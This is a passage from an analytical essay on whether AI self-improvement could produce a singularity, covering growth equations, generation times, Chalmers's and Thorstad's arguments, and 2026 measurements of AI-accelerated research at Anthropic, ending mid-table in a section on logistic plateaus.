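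In Yudkowsky's view, whether self-improvement leads to runaway growth depends on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from using its gains to improve itself. If returns are poor enough, the process stalls. Suppose that 1,000 units of thinking improve an AI by the logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.908. If the AI adds this gain to its original effort, the next gain rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Somewhat better returns produce steady exponential growth like that of the world economy, and only strong returns produce an explosion. Yudkowsky thought returns were strong, but he expected even a careful formal theory to answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions about the process, not to predict its speed.

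### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth that is faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from using a power of A and is not true of accelerating growth in general.

He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function, f(A). The time needed to climb a small step is the height of the step divided by the speed at that point, so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

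t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

There is a singularity at t* if and only if the sum is finite. When f(A) is A log A, the proportional growth rate is log A, which keeps rising as A grows, but so slowly that the sum is infinite. A system that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four, yet its level is finite at every date. This is double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

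Moravec found the same behaviour in 2003, and that squaring the logarithm was enough to restore the singularity. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes an exchange between Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge in which Kurzweil thought a logarithm was easier to justify than a power greater than 1. His example was a network with n users, which he expected to be worth log n to each user and therefore n log n in total. Ord suggests that the combined contribution of AI researchers could grow in a similar way if each one contributed slightly more as their numbers grew.

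Functions like A log A fall in a very narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity, and a little duplicated effort would push the growth out of that range. Ord says he would have treated such functions as a footnote if all improvement were continuous.

### Generation time

In an equation for dA/dt, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, AI improves in rounds. Human or AI researchers design a new system, a company trains it, and only then can it help with research. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

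The first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much this length matters. As Yudkowsky describes it, each neutron in the pile of uranium and graphite led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the total doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If the pile had reached the same factor without them, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

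Generation time also determines whether a singularity is possible. With r = 2, the continuous equation takes A from 1 to infinity in exactly one year. If improvement instead comes in yearly rounds, each of which adds A² to the current level, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and 3.3 million after five. This growth is double exponential, but it doesn't produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

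A can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A eventually passes every limit. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps.

A singularity, in which intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, depends far more on how quickly the rounds of self-improvement shorten than on how much each one achieves. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and adding the same small amount of intelligence each time is enough to reach infinity. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their total length eventually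 exceeds any number of years. About 12,000 of these rounds fit into the first ten years, but there is no singularity even if every round improves the AI by an astronomical factor.

A shrinking doubling time is also not enough to show that a singularity is coming. In the example with yearly rounds, A doubles almost eleven times in the fifth year, or about once a month, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero. Yet there is no singularity, because every round still takes a year.

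Ord illustrates the effect of generation time with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. Researchers who run on the faster computers then need one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. The table compares this with two cases in which each doubling takes at least a fixed minimum time, with speed starting at 1 in all cases.

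| Time (years) | No minimum | Three-month minimum | One-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 16 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 32 |

Any minimum doubling time, however short, rules out the singularity. With a three-month minimum, growth becomes exponential, with speed multiplying by 16 every year. For the first three and three-quarter years, though, the curve is the same as the one that goes to infinity.

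Three months is a realistic figure to try because Chan and colleagues report that training a leading AI model can take that long or longer. They say developers can get around this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or by using more efficient methods that shorten the training needed to reach a given level. They consider it unclear how much either approach could help.

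Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, using a continuous model in which AI improvements take a fixed time to reach the research workforce. Any such delay removes the singularity, whatever the value of r. If λ/β is above 1, long-run growth is double exponential, which is faster than in the table because each round multiplies capability by more than the last. With a three-month delay and a ratio of 1.386, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold improvement would become a millionfold one after 6.4 months and a trillionfold one after another 6.4.

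These proofs do not show that a minimum generation time exists. Li and colleagues say their proof does not cover a system with a second, instantaneous feedback loop, and some loops in AI research are already very short. An AI can redesign its surrounding software in seconds, whereas developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the slow parts do not change, since software around a fixed model can help it only so much. This is a reasonable engineering judgement. A singularity would instead require that some complete loop can become shorter without limit.

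### Where the equations stop applying

Almost nobody who builds these models expects A to become infinite. Solomonoff wrote that when equations in science predict an infinity, they usually stop being valid as it approaches. Sandberg's survey found few, if any, people who thought infinite progress plausible. He compared the infinities in growth models with those in theories of gravity, which show where a theory stops working but don't make it useless elsewhere.

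A famous population forecast recently failed in this way. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola, the same kind of curve that r above 1 produces, to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed. According to Sandberg, the data stopped following the curve around 1970, more than fifty years before that date. The hyperbola had still described a long period of accelerating growth that no single exponential would have fitted.

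Some infinities come only from the choice of scale. For example, when a machine's exam score reaches 100 per cent, its odds of a correct answer become infinite. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where physicists found that an infinity in the original equations came from the choice of coordinates. But taking the logarithm of A can't create or remove a singularity, because A and its logarithm become infinite on the same date.

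Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. As AI took over more of the research, rounds of improvement would shorten from human speed towards machine speed, and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would continue as a much faster exponential. Eventually the improvements would run out and growth would level off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also predicts that friction will slow growth well before a singularity, producing an S-shaped curve.

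Accelerating growth can look like the start of a singularity without leading to one. If capability grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would be about 310 times higher after a year but would never become infinite. It could also level off the month after the measurements stopped. Ord accepts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but no finite set of data can prove that one will happen, because the returns at higher levels of capability may be different. Li and colleagues add that chance would make the date uncertain. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and even for an observer who knew every parameter, the uncertainty would stay the same in proportion to the time remaining.

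Ord lists several possible ceilings on this growth. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. The best possible silicon chips or neural networks might fall far short of what physics allows, the available training data might lack essential information, or flaws in the starting AI might stop progress early. Some of these limits could take effect near human level, but the growth equation does not imply that they would. In the example with the three-month minimum, computers would become a million times faster in less than eight years, so a ceiling at that speed would stop the growth long after the machines had outpaced any human researcher.

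AI progress could be disruptive without accelerating indefinitely. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and never improves on that, which would still fit a decade of progress into each year. Solomonoff did not believe the infinite growth in his model would happen, but he thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold before the equations stopped holding. To convey what that would be like, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear power, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year.

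## Whether the argument for runaway growth holds

The growth equations show what follows if returns to self-improvement are strong, but they can't show that the returns are strong. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to argue for runaway growth from more basic premises. His 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into an argument that critics could attack step by step. In simplified form, it has four premises:

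1. There will be human-level AI.
2. People or machines will extend human-level AI to AI that is better than any human.
3. The extension will repeat, each system leading to a better one, until AI far exceeds human intelligence.
4. Nothing will defeat the process before then.

Chalmers used "far exceeds" to describe a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, and most critics have focused on the third.

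### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers supported the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. He also argued that a computer could in principle simulate a brain closely enough to do whatever the brain does. Philosophers such as John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus doubted that computers could match the human mind. Chalmers replied that the argument requires only that machines perform as well as people, whether or not they think the same way. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues in detail against Chalmers but grants this premise for the sake of argument.

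The computer scientist Toby Walsh disputed the second premise in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He argued that believers in a singularity treat the human level as a tipping point, although Copernicus and Darwin should have taught people not to assume that they occupy a special place in nature. A machine could reach human level and then be as hard to improve further as human intelligence has been.

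The argument can survive this objection because human level matters economically. AI researchers are human, so a machine that matches them can do their job, and a company can run many copies of it. But Walsh is right that nothing sudden has to happen at human level, because machines can take over parts of that job long before they match people at everything.

In a bolder reply, a commenter on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper argued that humans must be close to "the stupidest possible things that could design things smarter than them", since they had only just become intelligent enough to do science. If so, there is plenty of room for intelligence above the human level. But the third premise depends on how quickly intelligence could rise beyond that level, which is a separate question.

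### Whether each step leads to another

Chalmers based the third premise on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if the thesis is slightly weakened, so that each gain is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), intelligence levels off at less than three times its starting level.

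Chalmers briefly supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He wrote that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that we can't infer from it what will happen after many rounds of improvement. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but did not design computers. These replies defeat the Turing example but leave open whether the thesis is true.

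Bostrom expressed the same idea as a fraction. The speed at which intelligence rises equals the design effort spent on improving it ("optimisation power") divided by how strongly the problem resists improvement ("recalcitrance"). Thorstad finds that many of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance describe a burst of early progress that could soon end. For example, engineers who had built the first computer simulation of a brain could probably speed it up quickly, but Bostrom concedes that they might soon run into diminishing returns. According to Harris, Bostrom also assumed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months, when the effort had grown enormously.

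Thorstad has five reasons of his own for doubting that intelligence will grow explosively. He starts with the burden of proof. A thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. In Bostrom's model it takes less than 18 months. Thorstad considers the claim that intelligence will grow this fast implausible from the outset, and thinks a few suggestive considerations fall far short of supporting it. He expects few people to dispute that the claim is false.

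In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and asked about a milder version of the argument for runaway growth, in which AI does nearly all research and development and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Just over half of those who answered gave this argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. Their opinions are not evidence about growth rates, and they predate everything measured in 2026, but they suggest that informed people take the claim seriously.

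Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back, which eventually leaves only the wary ones at the bottom. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued over that period only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same decline because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

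The decline is real, but the chip example also supports the case for runaway growth. Capacity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years, and sustaining that growth took eighteen times the research effort. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have grown far more than eighteenfold. This comparison ignores the factories that someone would still have had to build, but it shows that harder problems stop an explosion only if difficulty grows faster than the artificial workforce. In the growth equation, this is the comparison between β and λ. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

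He also expects physical limits. Putting more transistors on a chip uses more energy and gives off more heat, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such limits must eventually end the growth of computing power. They are weaker evidence against runaway growth in software, because better algorithms get more out of existing chips, and they don't show that AI would plateau near human intelligence.

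Another of his reasons is that better hardware has brought weak returns. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad doubts that anyone can say what that would mean.

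Part of this contrast comes from the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in odds. The results for weather and oil don't depend on Elo, so the objection still partly holds. But none of these tasks is AI research, and a better measure would be how much an improved model speeds up development of the next one.

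Thorstad's remaining objection is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the last tenth at all, the algorithm never runs more than ten times faster. Another commenter on Harris's summary replied that the inputs to AI progress can partly replace one another. Developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. The most technical part of the dispute is now about whether other inputs can replace computing power.

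### Computing power for experiments

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms while the supply of chips stays the same. A company might then have the equivalent of a million researchers, all of them waiting to test their ideas on the same machines. Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If research labour L and computing power C both start at 1 and matter equally, the standard formula for the speed of progress is:

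speed = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C, and a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times faster. When σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up progress, however many researchers are added. The limit is 16-fold if σ is 0.8, fivefold if it is 0.7 and twofold if it is 0.5.

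Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025, using figures for staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted total computing power, σ came out well above 1, and an explosion without new chips looked possible. When they adjusted for the growing size of the leading models, which means each realistic test needs more computing power, σ came out close to zero. They could not tell from the data which calculation was right. The first is closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from small models, and the second if they have to test ideas at full scale.

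Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, is the best-known defender of the view that an explosion could happen anyway. Better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop failing ones sooner, so they get more from the same machines. In a 2025 forecast with Tom Houlden, Davidson allowed the ratio λ/β to range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers both progress that peters out and a very fast explosion. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth.

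Some algorithms help little unless models are large, a further difficulty that Davidson (2026) has since examined in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient for a small model and four times as efficient for one that uses 100,000 times more computing power. Past efficiency gains may therefore have come partly from the growing supply of chips, in which case gains would shrink if the supply stopped growing. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for a software-only explosion. He guesses that the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and model size changes little in that time. He asks them to publish data that would test this.

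### Measured acceleration in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provided the first detailed evidence from inside a leading company. Anthropic had let METR examine unpublished data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

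METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may have been lower either because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low or because Anthropic fits its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

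A speed-up can have causes other than AI. METR was confident that Anthropic's did not come from increasing training compute more quickly, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026. Other causes, possibly including a switch in training methods, probably played a large part in late 2025. The switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025, because the first of them appeared in 2024 and early 2025, within METR's comparison period. Epoch AI found that these models made a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

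METR listed several reasons its estimate could be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of them: the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Anthropic's document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

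Outsiders can't check the most important part of the reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He admitted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a road map" for going faster. METR's assurance is still some evidence, because METR took no payment for the work and published its criticism of the redactions. But the attribution of the speed-up to AI rests on METR's judgement, not on published data.

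Figures on code and productivity appear to show much more than a doubling. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer was adding over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was twice the gain staff had reported with a previous model a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

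These numbers may be less contradictory than they appear. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains how a twofold acceleration could require a tenfold boost to research labour. Capability depends on training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Better algorithms require labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold.

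The agreement between Cotra's ten and the employees' twelve is suggestive, but Cotra's figure rests on a chain of assumptions and the employees' figure comes from a poll that METR distrusted. Cotra's calculation also assumes a value for σ, the quantity in dispute. Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour if σ is 1. With the formula above, it takes about 26 times as much if σ is 0.7, and it is impossible if σ is 0.5. So if AI labour did produce most of the acceleration, the most pessimistic estimates of σ are too low, at least until progress is a few times faster.

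Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Looking only at code, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some colleagues at METR disagreed. The condition is hard to meet, because AI can easily write longer programs than a person would for the same job.

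OpenAI's data also show an acceleration on another measure, pretraining loss, which is how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A company can lower its loss with larger training runs as well as with better algorithms, so the faster decline doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

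A sevenfold faster fall in loss also does not mean that capability rose seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. His examples, as reported in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家), are OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, so their improvement did not come simply from ever larger training runs.

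### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), for the threshold to be met, the company must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as would have taken two at the earlier pace, and automated research must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which by Cotra's reasoning would speed up progress much less.

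On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the filing, Anthropic did not identify those future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called that assessment uncertain.

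Anthropic had a good reason to include expectations. Benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will recognise an acceleration late. But an announcement based on a forecast adds little evidence that the forecast is correct, and METR was not allowed to describe the forecasts it had seen.

The observed figures were close to the threshold of two well before November. In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated that the numbers in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. The uncertainty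 in METR's main estimate runs from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### Why one doubling is not enough

Even if the doubling were certain, it would not show that the returns exponent r is above 1. In the growth equation, capability A grows at a proportional rate of k × A^(r − 1), and a useful new tool can double k once without changing r. An exponent above 1 means that the growth rate keeps rising as capability rises. The table shows three invented cases, with each growth rate given as a multiple of the starting rate.

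| Capability | One-off doubling (r = 1) | Continuing acceleration (r = 1.3) | Boost that fades (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |

All three cases look the same until capability has grown tenfold. After that, the first grows exponentially at a faster rate, the second heads toward a singularity, and the third eventually grows more slowly than it did before AI began to help. Anthropic's record resembles the first two rows. METR compared one earlier period with one later period, and its margin of error was too wide to show whether the rate was still rising within the later one.

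It would be evidence for an exponent above 1 if the growth rate doubled a second time and then a third, each after a similar proportional gain in capability. Computing power and the number of human researchers would have to keep growing at their old rates throughout, since a company can produce the same curve by suddenly buying more chips. The result would also depend on what A measures. The best candidate is the efficiency of a company's algorithms at a fixed amount of computing power, because the growth equation describes that quantity. METR saw estimates of this efficiency at Anthropic but could not publish them.

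Several years of progress at twice the old rate, without further acceleration, would still be evidence of a working feedback loop, though one that produced only exponential growth. Cotra points out that ideas run out faster when progress is faster, while the human workforce grows at about its old pace, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to maintain the new speed. A fixed boost, such as a tool that makes everyone ten times as productive and never improves, would speed up progress only temporarily.

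Some forecasters expect much more. Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude could be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Sceptics have reason to take these forecasts seriously, since the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR saw no bottleneck that would halt progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about that because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. The extrapolations also assume that the acceleration compounds, and the table's second and third columns differ on whether it does.

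This evidence gives Chalmers's third premise better support than it had when Thorstad wrote. Thorstad asked for evidence that machines could speed up their own improvement, beyond a single example from Turing's time, and there is now a measured case in which they probably did. His central point still stands, because the measurement covers one company for about a year, and a singularity would require the same returns to hold while capability multiplies many more times.

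### What could defeat the process

Chalmers's fourth premise is partly about human choices. He considered disasters, a lack of interest in building better machines, and deliberate prevention as possible obstacles. He doubted that people would hold back for long, because whoever builds more capable AI first can expect economic and military advantages.

Events in 2026 gave both sides evidence. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the idea, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. METR, which was working inside Anthropic at the time, found the company moving at about twice its former speed. But people were still running the process. METR learned that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant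 and showed only early signs of doing important work alone. Anthropic said it did not expect to be able to let Claude design successive models safely without meaningful human oversight.

A slowdown also requires a way to decide when companies should stop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but showed that a limit on loss alone could stop a less capable model before a more capable one. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on the capability index, compared with o3's 149. Kaplan would add capability tests, direct tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at each company, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The waiting period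 would set a minimum time between model generations, which would rule out a mathematical singularity but not very fast growth.

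## A limited singularity: AI that levels off near human level

In a limited singularity, AI progress reaches a limit close to what people can do. Pauses and waiting periods, by contrast, would slow progress without limiting how far it could eventually go. Forecasts that AI will "level off" often sound alike but place the limit at very different levels, and evidence for one level may not bear on another.

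### Where the ceiling might be

Some people expect a *general plateau*, in which AI stops improving near human level at everything. Machines would write, plan, calculate and do research about as well as capable people, perhaps faster and for less money, but new models would hardly improve on old ones. In an *uneven plateau*, AI stops improving near human level at some kinds of work, such as choosing which research question deserves a year's effort, but goes far beyond people at others, such as proving theorems. With a *distant ceiling*, AI stops improving only once it is far above human level.

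Solomonoff, Sandberg and Ord all expected growth to end somewhere, but a machine that levels off only after surpassing every human institution fits the singularity scenario rather than a limited singularity. Nothing grows exponentially for ever, but that is only a reason to expect a distant ceiling. To argue for a general or uneven plateau, one needs a further reason why AI would stop somewhere between a competent professional and the best research institutions.

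### The logistic curve

The usual equation for growth that levels off adds one factor to exponential growth:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

A is the level reached so far, g is the growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling, the proportional growth rate is 10 per cent lower than at the start. At half the ceiling it is 50 per cent lower, and as A approaches K it falls towards zero. The solution, with A₀ as the starting level, is:

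A(t) = K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−gt))

The table starts each curve at 1 with a growth rate of 1.

| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 148 | 129 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 523 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 957 | 10.0 |

A logistic curve is steepest at its inflection point, which is always at half the ceiling. The inflection comes at time 2.2 if the ceiling is 10 and at time 6.9 if the ceiling is 1,000. Each further tenfold rise in the ceiling delays it by 2.3.

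At time 2, the curve with the ceiling of 1,000 is less than 1 per cent below the exponential, a gap too small to detect in measurements of AI. An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, and METR reports that the choice of tasks alone often makes this uncertain by a factor of two either way. Early data therefore provide little evidence about a distant ceiling. They are much better for ruling out a low one, because a ceiling of 10 is refuted once anything reaches 11.

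METR declines to fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because it has seen no slowdown in their growth. When all the data come from the early part of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### An inflection in June 2025?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (9 February 2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had found that a logistic curve put the inflection far in the future, but their best-fitting curve put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date. They concluded that a plateau was about as well supported as continued exponential growth.

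This curve would level off at twice its height at the inflection, so its ceiling can be roughly estimated from METR's data. On the original tasks, METR estimated a time horizon of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. Linear interpolation between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The next table compares this ceiling with later estimates.

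| Model and date of first estimate | Basis | Time horizon (hours) | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | Original tasks | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Enlarged task set, as first published | 14.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | After METR's correction in March | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Corrected, unpublished tasks only | 7.2 | 2.1 |
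| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Enlarged task set | about 16 | 4.7 |

METR published the figure for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on the paper. That result alone was weak evidence against the plateau, because its confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty. The interval for Opus 4.6 was also very wide, from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, but even its lower end was above 3.4 hours.

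The comparison isn't entirely fair to Ge and colleagues, because METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which raised the scores of recent models. On the new tasks, o3 scored 121 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 214. If the inflection had still come in June, the ceiling based on these scores would be about five and a half hours. All three estimates for Opus 4.6 exceed that too, though the lower end of the model's confidence interval does not. Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

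Newer models have gone beyond what METR's old tasks could measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated that figure from Anthropic's capability index, so it is much weaker evidence than a test. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

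### Why the curve fitted so well

The logistic curve failed as a forecast even though it had fit the existing data far better than the other models. Ge and colleagues compared five models by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured time horizons. The square root of that average gives a typical error in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
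|---|---|---|
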